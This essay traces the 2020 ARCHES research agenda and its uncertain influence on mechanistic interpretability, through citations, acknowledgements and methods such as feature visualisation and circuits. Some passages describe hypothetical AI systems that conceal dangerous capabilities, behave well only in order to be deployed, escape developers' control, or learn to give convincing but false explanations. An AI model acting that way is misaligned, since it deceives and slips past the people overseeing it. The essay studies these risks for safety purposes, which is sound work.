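# The ARCHES call for AI transparency and the rise of mechanistic interpretability, 2020–2025

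## What ARCHES asked of transparency research in 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining its internals. Between 2020 and 2025 it grew from a specialist pursuit into a large field of artificial intelligence research. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) described 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, the first of which was transparency and explainability. We need a fairly exact account of what they wanted before we can judge whether the report contributed to the field's growth and how much of what they wanted the field has since supplied.

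Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), is dated 30 May, and the manuscript is dated 11 June.

### Networks that nobody wrote

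A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1.5, and the constant is 1, the sum is 1 − 1.5 + 1, so the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1 and the rule makes the activation 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

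The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. No programmer writes down the resulting rule, so a person who has the files can read every weight, record every activation, and still not know why the network called one photograph a cat. Critch and Krueger likewise point out that running an AI system can in principle produce a perfect log of its internal states, but whether anyone can understand the log depends on how transparency research turns out.

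### Delegation and prepotence

ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. Critch and Krueger prefer this to the more usual term "alignment" (making a system behave in accordance with somebody's values) because alignment becomes hard to define once many people with different values have a stake. They sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems. They place transparency in the simplest category, "single/single", where one human, or one institution united enough to count as one, delegates to one system.

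On this account, delegation requires three human abilities. Comprehension, which transparency research serves, is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, and control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when the other two fail. In the running example, a chief executive, Alice, needs to have some idea of what her employee Bob can do, to explain her wishes to him, and to be able to cancel his building pass. In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch described comprehension as information passing from Bob to Alice and instruction as information passing from Alice to Bob.

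People cannot really put themselves in a neural network's position as they can in another person's. Critch and Krueger cite an image classifier with 86% accuracy on a standard collection of tiny photographs. By altering one pixel per image, testers could make it mislabel 68.36% of the images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 73.22%. They also cite a toy turtle that another classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Critch and Krueger are interested less in these errors than in people's surprise at them. If a network fails in ways that people find bizarre, then people's expectations of the network are generalising badly, as well as the network itself.

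ARCHES also relies on the concept of prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. A technology can meet the first condition but not the second. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives the example of a robot salesman that covers the world's roofs with very cheap solar panels. It might upend geopolitics, but people could stop it by not answering the door. Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that could make a system unstoppable: doing science and engineering without human help, replicating very fast, and manipulating whole societies. ARCHES does not start from the older notion of superintelligence because none of these capabilities requires a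 machine that outperforms people at everything.

ARCHES uses "misaligned" in an unusually narrow sense, calling a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he would rather have said "unsurvivable", but some readers of the draft preferred the familiar word. Critch and Krueger think most prepotent systems would be misaligned unless their makers took great care, because people need particular ranges of temperature, air, water and food, and machines mostly do not. They did not think that any system deployed in 2020 posed a risk on this scale.

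### The accidents transparency was meant to prevent

Critch and Krueger classify the ways a misaligned prepotent system could come to be deployed by asking four questions about its developers in order. Was a single team mainly responsible? Did the team recognise that the system was or would become prepotent? Did it recognise the misalignment? Did it consent to the deployment? The first "no" determines the type of risk, and if every answer is "yes", the deployment was deliberate. They propose transparency as a safeguard against the three middle types, in which the team did not recognise the prepotence, did not recognise the misalignment, or did not consent to the deployment.

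Unrecognised prepotence can arise before or after release. Developers may fail to assess a system properly, or they may release one that is harmless at first and becomes powerful later through interactions with the world that they do not monitor closely enough. Worse, the system's behaviour may conceal what it can do, even if it has no intention to deceive. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this might happen. A selection process might favour systems that happen to obscure the capabilities people consider dangerous, or a system that can plan and reason about people might work around the measures meant to prevent its deployment as it pursues its assigned objective.

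In unrecognised misalignment, the developers know or suspect that the system is prepotent and intend it to do some large and permanent good, but they overestimate how compatible its behaviour is with human survival. Here too the system may mislead them. Tests of outward behaviour are weakest in this case, because a system that behaves well in order to be deployed can pass the same tests as one that behaves well regardless.

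Involuntary deployment covers cases where developers recognize the danger but still lose control of the system, whether through a careless release, theft by hackers or soldiers, or the running system's own escape. It also covers systems that become dangerous after release because of events their developers never intended. Transparency would help less directly here. Development teams may come to rely on AI to secure their own computers, and Critch and Krueger suggest that people could use transparency tools to inspect those AI systems.

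The list omits the case in which no single team is responsible, where several companies' decisions add up to a disaster that none of them chose. Critch said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he personally expected most of the likeliest risks to come from such cases. Under a separate research direction, Critch and Krueger do propose that people should be able to read the messages AI systems send one another, partly to help developers coordinate. But the transparency they describe for a single system could succeed completely and still do little to address Critch's main worry.

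### Six aims in two pages

The passage on transparency and explainability is about two pages long. Critch and Krueger use "transparency" for inspecting a system's inner workings and "explainability" for explaining the counterfactual dependencies of its decisions, meaning what would have had to change for a decision to come out differently. They note that people sometimes call the two together interpretability. The six aims below are an editorial grouping of remarks scattered across the passage, which does not list aims itself, and another reader might merge a couple of them.

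The most demanding aim in ARCHES is that anyone who deploys a powerful system should be highly confident beforehand that it will be safe. Its developers should understand its inner workings well enough "to determine that it is not misaligned and prepotent". The phrase is ambiguous, but it most sensibly means that the system must not be both at once. Critch and Krueger confirm this in the next research direction, where they mention a prediction that a system is "non-prepotent and/or aligned". A developer can therefore show either that the system is too weak to be unstoppable or that people would survive it. Searching for problems and finding none is not enough to determine this. When discussing formal proofs of safety, Critch and Krueger add that it would be undesirable to learn by experiment whether a deployed system will overthrow human society.

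Critch and Krueger also hope for record-keeping inside AI systems, which people could use to detect "undesirable cognitive patterns" before these led to harmful acts. They compare this to the accounts businesses must keep of their decisions and actions. Tax authorities and others can inspect those accounts, which makes it at least somewhat harder to spend company money on crime. A raw log of activations would not be enough, because people could not readily find undesirable patterns in it. This aim has the least support in the text, since it appears as a "social analogue", and they say the more precise passages that follow such analogies should supersede them. When they return to the comparison while discussing messages between systems, they also concede that auditing rules work only in part, since a company can usually still abuse or get around the legitimate channels.

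On prediction, ARCHES argues that powerful systems will probably come to act too fast for people to watch them all the time. The better people understand a system, the less it will surprise them. Critch and Krueger apply this to rudimentary systems as well as powerful ones, which makes prediction the easiest of the six to test on ordinary models. Explanations after the fact also count if they improve people's forecasts of what the system will do next.

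ARCHES is most emphatic about the need for faithful explanations. It discusses a system, from 2016 work by Hendricks and colleagues, that explains in ordinary English why it classified a picture as it did. The explanations are fluent but do not always match the procedure that produced the classification, and Critch and Krueger call them "rationalizations". They insist that explainability is there "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". They argue that if developers reward a system whenever people find its explanation convincing, then a system that has made a mistake can earn the reward by hiding it. The developers will then have trained a deceptive system without meaning to, which Critch and Krueger think could worsen all three of the risks that transparency was supposed to reduce.

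Critch and Krueger also want explainability to be part of training. A good measure of how explainable a system is could become an objective in its own right, or a constraint on what training may produce. A developer who now minimises an error *E* would instead minimise *E* + λ*U*, where *U* measures how hard the system is to understand and λ sets how much that matters. (The formula is a standard way to express such a trade-off and does not appear in the report.) One benefit would be to rule out some behaviour altogether, since a system that must remain explicable cannot do things that nobody could explain. Because people's ratings are slow and costly to gather, Critch and Krueger suggest supplementing them with frequent automatic scores from software built to follow human dialogue. But if *U* goes down whenever a person or program merely rates an explanation as satisfactory, the training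 rewards the rationalisations they warn against. They acknowledge this problem in later directions, where they cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warn that too much optimisation for human satisfaction could end in accidental deception.

The last aim, better human judgement, comes from a remark that researchers should next study which features of an explanation people instinctively prefer and which help them judge better. Critch and Krueger cite psychological work in which people favour simple explanations, and ones they can reuse for later predictions and interventions. Explanations with these features may or may not improve judgement. A simple account of a complicated decision could please readers but make them worse at spotting errors, so an experiment that measures only how much people like an explanation cannot show whether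 it helps them judge better.

### Smaller proposals and a warning

Some of the research the passage suggests has little to do with the internals of neural networks. Critch and Krueger mention robots that move in ways that make their goals plain. The method assumes that a human onlooker updates a guess about the robot's goal with each movement, and it picks movements that quickly lead the onlooker to the right guess. An arm reaching for one of two cups might swing wide early on, which is less efficient but lets a person nearby tell which cup it is reaching for. Related work has robots choose sequences of actions that people can anticipate. For single decisions, ARCHES describes methods that pick out the few features of an input whose small changes would most affect the output, which gives a simple local account of a rule too complicated to state in full. The passage gives one sentence to visualisation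 tools for networks, including early work in the journal *Distill*.

ARCHES considers the side effects of each research direction it covers. Good transparency tools let engineers understand what they are building, which can help them build much more complex systems. If the tools speed up development in this way but fail on systems that are close to prepotent, they would hasten the arrival of systems they could not make safe. Critch and Krueger call this "a precarious situation for humanity". In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch added that institutions that understand each of their systems separately can put more of them to work sooner, while nobody understands how all those systems interact.

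### Whether it was a call at all

"Call" is a loose word for *ARCHES* (2020), because Critch and Krueger say they argue for no particular order of priority among its 29 directions. Transparency comes first because the report starts with the case of one human and one AI system, and starts that case with comprehension. They expected people to pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety, and they did not guarantee that any would be useful. On his web page for the report, Critch describes it as "very far from an authoritative or final statement". In the interview he called it a survey, "a view rather than a plan". His host pointed out that, according to page 33, readers may view it as a very coarse, very long-term research agenda, and Critch agreed. The report does not score research areas against one another, though Critch later did so in a follow-up post, *Some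 AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*.

Critch came closest to calling for transparency research when he gave career advice on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He told listeners to "get into transparency now" because in ten years they would be in high demand. No big technology company was yet beating its rivals by visualising its models better, but he expected that to change once engineers' limited understanding of their own systems became the obstacle to the next product. This forecast makes it harder to credit ARCHES with the field's later growth, since Critch expected much of that growth to happen anyway.

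### What would count as success

Critch and Krueger set no threshold for any of the aims, so the standard used below is also editorial. An aim counts as met if researchers have shown that a method achieves it on models like those developers release, reliably enough to base a decision on. It counts as partly met if they have shown this only for small models, selected cases or deliberately planted flaws, or if the method helps but is not enough to support a conclusion by itself. Otherwise the aim is not met, either because the tests went badly or because nobody has run them, which are two cases worth distinguishing.

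| Aim | Met if | Partly met if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing before release | Developers can determine from a model's internals, before release, that it is not both misaligned and prepotent, and outsiders can check the finding | Internal evidence informs the decision but could not settle it, or reveals only some kinds of flaw |
| Internal records | People monitoring a model in ordinary use can detect harmful patterns in its internals before harmful acts follow | Such patterns show up in trials, or only when people already know what to look for |
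| Prediction | People who have studied the internals forecast behaviour in new situations better than people who have seen only the behaviour | The advantage holds for a few narrow behaviours |
| Faithful explanation | Explanations match the process behind each decision, mistaken decisions included | They match sometimes, and people cannot always tell when |
| Explainability in training | Training for explainability yields models that people really do understand better, at a tolerable cost in performance | It works at small scale, or at a heavy cost |
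| Better human judgement | People decide measurably better with the explanations than without them | The benefit is confined to certain tasks or to specialists |

Several of these aims do not specify a method. If an easier technique that ignores a model's internals works as well, such an aim may be met without mechanistic interpretability deserving much of the credit. The aims concerning knowledge before release and internal records are exceptions, since both require looking inside the model.

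Throughout the table, "met" means met for the models of the period. Researchers can test their methods only on the systems they have, and nobody would want to build a prepotent system as a test case. Critch and Krueger's warning centered on whether the same methods would work on a system nearing prepotence. A good result on a weaker model answers that question only if there is some reason to think the method will scale.

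## Dates, citations and authors' statements as evidence of influence

If ARCHES shaped mechanistic interpretability, researchers who took up its aims would probably have cited it, borrowed some of its unusual vocabulary or thanked Critch and Krueger, and the field's work should have shifted towards those aims after mid-2020. If the two developed independently, the field's main methods and the safety argument for them should predate ARCHES, and researchers should credit their ideas to other people.

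Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Interpretability research could have turned towards safety after 2020 with or without ARCHES, because people hardly needed the report to suggest that they might catch a dangerous system by looking inside it. The use of older methods does not rule out influence either, since a report can redirect an existing field. Evidence is more useful when it would be surprising under one of the accounts, such as a researcher explaining her work in terms of prepotence, a concept from ARCHES, or a landmark paper whose authors credit a different source.

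### What existed before May 2020

People were examining the insides of neural networks long before Critch and Krueger recommended it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) go back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert studied which functions particular networks could and could not represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that networks can learn internal representations of concepts, and in 1991 Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus displayed what the layers of an image classifier respond to, which is edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the deeper ones. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers trained many probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a property such as sentence length from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues add that people studying language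 and people studying images often treated their work as separate, and only later came together under the name mechanistic interpretability.

Critch and Krueger knew some of this work. To show that engineers could act on their transparency proposal, they called it an area of active research and cited visualisation tools by Yosinski and colleagues (2015) and by Chris Olah and colleagues (2017). The most important publication for the chronology is *Zoom In*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published on 10 March 2020, 81 days before CHAI announced ARCHES. *Zoom In* argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. All six authors were then at OpenAI. According to the survey's history, this article and the earlier visualisation studies laid the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability.

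Around the middle of 2020, the thread of articles that included *Zoom In* had a chat channel with more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers at several institutions were working on related projects. ARCHES, released at the end of May, is unlikely to have prompted all of this activity.

Publication dates can mislead because drafts circulate before publication. Critch says he spent two years writing and thinking about ARCHES, and some of the web pages in its bibliography have access dates from June and July 2019, so someone at OpenAI might have read a draft before writing *Zoom In*. The acknowledgements contain no evidence of this. Critch thanks 18 people for conversations that each lasted at least three uninterrupted hours, and eight others for editorial comments, but none of *Zoom In*'s six authors is among them.

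The ARCHES bibliography does not include *Zoom In*, although the manuscript is dated three months later. If Critch and Krueger had finished most of the text in 2019, as the access dates suggest, the omission means little, but it is consistent with the two groups giving each other's work only modest attention.

### The safety argument before ARCHES

Even if the methods predate ARCHES, the paper could still have supplied the reason to care about them. Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, so the link they drew between transparency and human extinction was plausibly original.

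Olah was certainly interested in AI safety more generally four years before ARCHES. In 2016 he was the second author, after Dario Amodei, of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in machine learning. Both men also co-wrote a landmark interpretability paper from the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Critch and Krueger review *Concrete Problems* and list its five research areas, which include avoiding side effects and exploring safely but not interpretability. *Concrete Problems* therefore does not show whether Olah thought interpretability was a way to achieve safety.

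More than two months before ARCHES, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote a post presenting *Zoom In* to readers worried about AI risk as transparency research worth their time. The article had just appeared, and Hubinger thought it made specific, testable claims "upon which you might actually be able to build a field". He had written about Olah's views on the safety of advanced AI in 2019, and he returned to them in the post. On his account, Olah believed that machine learning should become more like the natural sciences and seek understanding first.

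Hubinger's case was looser than the one in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger wanted developers to establish, before release, that a particular system was not both misaligned and prepotent. Hubinger's post opens without such a test, expressing only the hope that a proper science of neural networks could get started. If later researchers had adopted the stricter demand in Critch and Krueger's terms, that would have been good evidence that ARCHES influenced them.

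Barez and colleagues instead make a related argument in different words. They justify the study of internals partly by the limits of outward tests, arguing that training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour are not robust against failures such as "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Critch and Krueger had made nearly the same point about systems whose good behaviour conceals what they would do once released, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for it. Two groups can easily reach this argument separately, and both the term and the citation suggest that Hubinger's work was the source.

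### Citations and stated debts

The survey does not cite ARCHES. Its reference list, alphabetical by first author, goes from Cox to Csordás with no entry for Critch. Its history of the field does not mention ARCHES either, and neither "prepotence" nor "delegation" appears in its headings or its opening account of why the field matters.

The lack of a citation to ARCHES in one survey of methods is modest evidence against the report's influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a survey would have had a 50% chance of citing ARCHES if the report had shaped the field, and a 10% chance if it had not. The chance of finding no citation is then 50% if ARCHES shaped the field and 90% if it did not. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would lower the probability of influence from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. The shift would be smaller if surveys of methods rarely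 cite research agendas at all.

A survey from 2026 is also rather late to serve as evidence of ARCHES's influence. *Zoom In* came out before ARCHES, so it cannot show that influence either. The reference lists of Anthropic's main interpretability papers from 2021 onwards would be a better test because those papers appeared sooner after ARCHES. But a citation would not prove much by itself, since researchers often open a paper by citing several agendas to explain why the subject matters, even though they chose it for other reasons.

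A direct statement from the researchers is stronger evidence, and one exists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on 22 December 2021, extended the approach of *Zoom In* to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A post announcing the work, *Transformer Circuits*, quotes the group's summary, in which they ask whether people can reverse engineer such models into programs that humans understand, then say, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." *Distill* was the journal that published *Zoom In*. Olah, the corresponding author of the 2021 paper, is the only person listed as an author on both papers. Anthropic's running list of this work, the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes further papers from March and June 2022.

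The people who extended the method to language models name an inspiration here that predates ARCHES. A one-line summary doesn't list every influence, and some of the 25 authors may well have read Critch and Krueger. Still, ARCHES isn't needed to explain the path from the visualisations of 2017 to the articles of 2020 and the language-model work of 2021.

### Critch's scores of November 2020

On 19 November 2020 Critch ranked research areas, which he and Krueger had declined to do in ARCHES. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave ten areas scores out of ten for how much further work on them would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. He also scored how neglected each area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He described all the scores as entirely subjective.

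| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
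| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training systems to interact) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Interpretability ties for the highest score for helpfulness. Preference learning scores lowest because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to sell things, and because he thought progress in getting systems to do what people want would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties.

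Critch gave three reasons for rating interpretability so highly. Only one, that developers who can interpret their systems will misjudge them less often, is prominent in the transparency passage of ARCHES. The other two concern relations between developers and the rest of society.

Critch expected growing "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on AI companies to bring about or avoid some large effect on society. A company can resist such a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. That claim is harder to sustain if the necessary technique is one year of research away rather than ten, and harder still if the technique already exists. Computer scientists who publish working solutions in advance therefore make it easier for lawmakers to require them, as long as the scientists do not, Critch adds, exaggerate how complete the solutions are. Interpretability could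 in this way help people hold systems and their designers accountable for the principles built into them, perhaps before those principles did serious damage.

A weak point in Critch's argument is that lawmakers can require tests of how systems behave, incident reports and limits on use without waiting for interpretability. A technique that only partly works might also serve companies better than the public, if companies can satisfy the law with explanations that sound right. Critch and Krueger had themselves warned about persuasive explanations, but as a danger in training systems rather than in regulating companies.

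Critch's remaining reason, which he thought might be the most important, is that interpretability could help rival institutions and nations trust one another. He feared that organisations relying heavily on AI would become opaque to each other, making it harder for them to cooperate and for anyone to govern them. This reasoning draws on his own mathematical work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, each can be programmed to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. In 2019 Critch showed that suitable programs can cooperate this way without an endless regress of reasoning about each other's reasoning. His proof uses a generalisation of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove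 about its own proofs.

Interpretability is a long way from supporting treaties, because reading a neural network's weights does not prove what the network will do. Critch presumably hoped that interpretability would give institutions something weaker than a proof but still good enough to rely on.

These reasons bear on the question of influence in two ways. First, Critch regarded interpretability as a response to an existing governance demand and remarked on an "increasing flurry" of work in fairness and interpretability, so he did not write as though he were founding a field. Second, the work he most admired was mostly outside mechanistic interpretability. He named seven papers as examples of high value to existential safety. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models simple enough to understand without extra engineering, co-wrote four of them. One, from 2018, is by Olah and colleagues. *Zoom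 In*, published eight months earlier, is not on the list.

If researchers had been following Critch's lead, we would expect more work on models designed to be interpretable, as Rudin advocates, and on transparency between institutions. Barez and colleagues give some space to models of Rudin's kind, but far more to methods for analysing networks after training. Their sections on safety applications cover editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour, monitoring it, and automating the research with software agents, none of which is a way for rival institutions to verify each other's systems.

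### How the forecast has fared

Critch scored the neglect of interpretability at 8 for 2015 and 6 for 2020, and forecast a score of 2 by 2030. The forecast four-point drop from 2020 to 2030 is tied with that of multi-agent reinforcement learning as the largest in his table. As in the podcast interview, he explained that companies would need interpretability to develop products faster.

He looks right so far about the amount of activity, with four years still to run. The references in the 2026 survey fill nearly fifty pages. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an account of interviews hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists mechanistic interpretability among the three research directions that most excited interviewees, along with behavioural tests and governance research. This suggests that mechanistic interpretability no longer lacks attention, at least among people concerned with AI safety.

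Critch called interpretability neglected "relative to its value", which depends on how much people need to understand. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. If the need has risen along with the number of researchers, neglect in Critch's sense may have fallen much less than a count of papers would suggest. A score of 2 by 2030 is possible if neglect is judged by the number of papers, but doubtful if it is judged relative to interpretability's value.

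Critch's explanation has less support than his forecast. Many leading researchers did work at companies, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. But Barez and colleagues say safety motivates many studies in the field, and they organise their discussion of interpretability's uses around safety rather than faster product development. Critch had said he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if all the work served commercial or military ends, but this evidence suggests he had less cause for worry than he expected.

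### People and money

Influence can also pass through people who never cite the source. At least two of the 26 people whom Critch thanked in ARCHES for conversations or comments went on to study the internals of models. Lawrence Chan, who commented on the text, was first author of a 2022 paper on causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about how a network works. In 2023 he published a paper on how small networks learn mathematical operations with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda. Nanda had co-written Anthropic's 2021 paper. Owain Evans, who took part in the three-hour conversations, co-wrote a 2025 paper on monitoring a language model's character traits through its activations. The survey cites Chan's two papers and Evans's one. Influence through these two men is possible, but its direction is unclear, since Critch was thanking them for helping him.

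The same reference list includes *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Krueger. They argue that auditors need to do more than question a system and read its answers. A researcher persuaded by that paper would be acting on a concern that recurs throughout ARCHES, but would have no reason to cite ARCHES.

The influence of career advice is even harder to trace through citations. Critch wrote his November post for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing areas, and he called work on interpretability "a pretty robustly safe and valuable career move". A student who took the advice would cite the methods she used, not the post that led her to them. The forum's editors selected the post for wider attention, but three of the people who replied to it, Paul Christiano, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, were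 already named in the ARCHES acknowledgements, so part of the discussion took place among people who knew the ideas. Many readers may have known ARCHES only from a summary. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, highlighted it in issue 103 but skipped the individual research directions, so anyone who read only that summary would have missed the two pages on transparency.

What influenced funders is even harder to judge from published papers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, put out funding calls that covered interpretability in 2021 and 2025, and researchers could answer them without knowing what the people who drafted them had read. The foundation was interested in advanced AI before ARCHES, whose bibliography lists a 2016 statement of the foundation's views by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Only the people who drafted the calls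 could tell us whether Critch and Krueger had any part in turning that interest towards interpretability.

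## From pictures of neurons to circuits in language models

A method can usually be traced to earlier ones because it reuses parts of them. If ARCHES redirected mechanistic interpretability, at least one step after May 2020 should be hard to explain from the step before it. Obvious examples would be a test for prepotence or a score for how hard a network is to understand, which training could then lower.

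### Pictures of what a neuron detects

Feature visualization produces an image to which a chosen neuron responds strongly. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas feature visualization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for

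*x*\* = argmax*ₓ* [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

where *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

The idea has roots in neuroscience, where experimenters study brain cells by finding the stimuli that make them fire most (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019). Erhan and colleagues brought the core of the method to artificial networks in 2009, according to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). Without constraints on the image, the method tends to produce speckled noise that excites the neuron but resembles nothing in a photograph. Much of the work up to 2017 therefore went into preventing this, for example by blurring the image as it develops or by shifting and rotating it at random between steps. Stronger constraints give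 more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the network or from the constraint.

Collecting photographs that activate a neuron is simpler than generating pictures, but the photographs can mislead. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting ears, fur or the grass behind the dogs. In one case from *Feature Visualization*, the first generated picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then had the program generate several different pictures. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron detected fur-like texture instead. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. This is the kind of prediction ARCHES wanted, but on a very small scale, because it covered one neuron's response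 and not how the network would label the spoon.

A picture shows what a neuron detects but not what the network does with the result. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined the pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. The estimate for neuron *i* is

*aᵢ* × ∂*y*/∂*aᵢ*

or the neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output score *y* rises as that activation increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3 and each extra unit would add 0.4 to the network's score for "labrador retriever". The detector's attribution is then 1.2. With an interactive diagram, a reader could click on the floppy-ear picture and see which detectors in earlier layers had contributed to it and which later ones it supported.

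The formula assumes that a neuron's effect grows in a straight line. If the labrador score stopped rising once the ear detector reached 2, the rate at 3 would be zero and so would the attribution, even though removing the ears might change the answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges reasons to doubt every attribution method then available. It also justifies the work on the grounds that explanations help people build confidence about how networks will behave in the real world. Olah and his colleagues had connected explanation with future behaviour two years before Critch and Krueger did, though without mentioning extinction.

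### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Attribution explains a network's response to one image at a time, but the weights apply to every image, so reading them would give a more general explanation. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah compares a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their names. The connections make no sense until somebody works out that one variable means "wheel" and another "car". Feature visualization could supply the names, and researchers could then read the weights between the variables.

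*Zoom In* based its programme on three claims, which it presented as speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction may be a single neuron or a combination such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another. The second claim is that the weights join features into circuits that people can understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

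One of its examples is a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Like other neurons in the network, it takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer's output, with a separate weight for each feature at each place in the patch. Its weights are highest for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. To see how this amounts to an algorithm, suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 1 for wheels at the bottom, 1 for windows at the top and 0 for either one elsewhere, and that the constant is −2. If a car is the right way up and the wheel and window detectors each have an activation of 2, the car neuron's activation is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Wheels alone at the bottom give 2 − 2 = 0. An upside-down car gives −2, which the neuron's rule turns into 0. Someone who reads these weights can therefore predict, without running the network, that the neuron will miss an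 upside-down car.

In the next layer, the real network spreads the car signal across neurons that mainly detect dogs, an example of what Olah and colleagues call superposition. They still thought that circuits made interpretability falsifiable, since a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In their most demanding test, they rebuilt the network's detectors for curved lines, setting every weight by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm. The rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that they understood the curve detectors, but it came from a programme in which researchers had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

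Universality affects how useful this work could be to a developer deciding whether to release a model. If the same circuits recur across models, researchers can reuse what they learned from the last model instead of redoing much of the work for each new one. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers of different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

Olah had begun trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and before publication he presented the ideas at several institutions, including Mila, where Krueger worked. Nothing indicates that Krueger attended. But if either project influenced the other at this stage, it may well have been the circuits work that influenced ARCHES.

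### Reading and writing in transformers

The first big change of direction after ARCHES was the move from images to language in 2021, when former members of the OpenAI team were at Anthropic. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's name and its communities, attributes the move to excitement about language models, especially GPT-3, which led many researchers to change subject. ARCHES is a poor explanation for the move, because Critch and Krueger's transparency passage favours neither language nor transformers. But GPT-3 and ARCHES both appeared in 2020, so the model's effect on later research could easily be mistaken for the report's.

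A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position a transformer keeps a list of numbers known as the residual stream, and every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. For the part of a layer that moves information between positions, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe the update in a form equivalent to

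*xᵢ*₊₁ = *xᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ* *hᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is the residual stream at layer *i* and each *hᵢⱼ* is the output of one attention head. Because heads add their results and do not overwrite what was there, a late head can use something that a much earlier head wrote.

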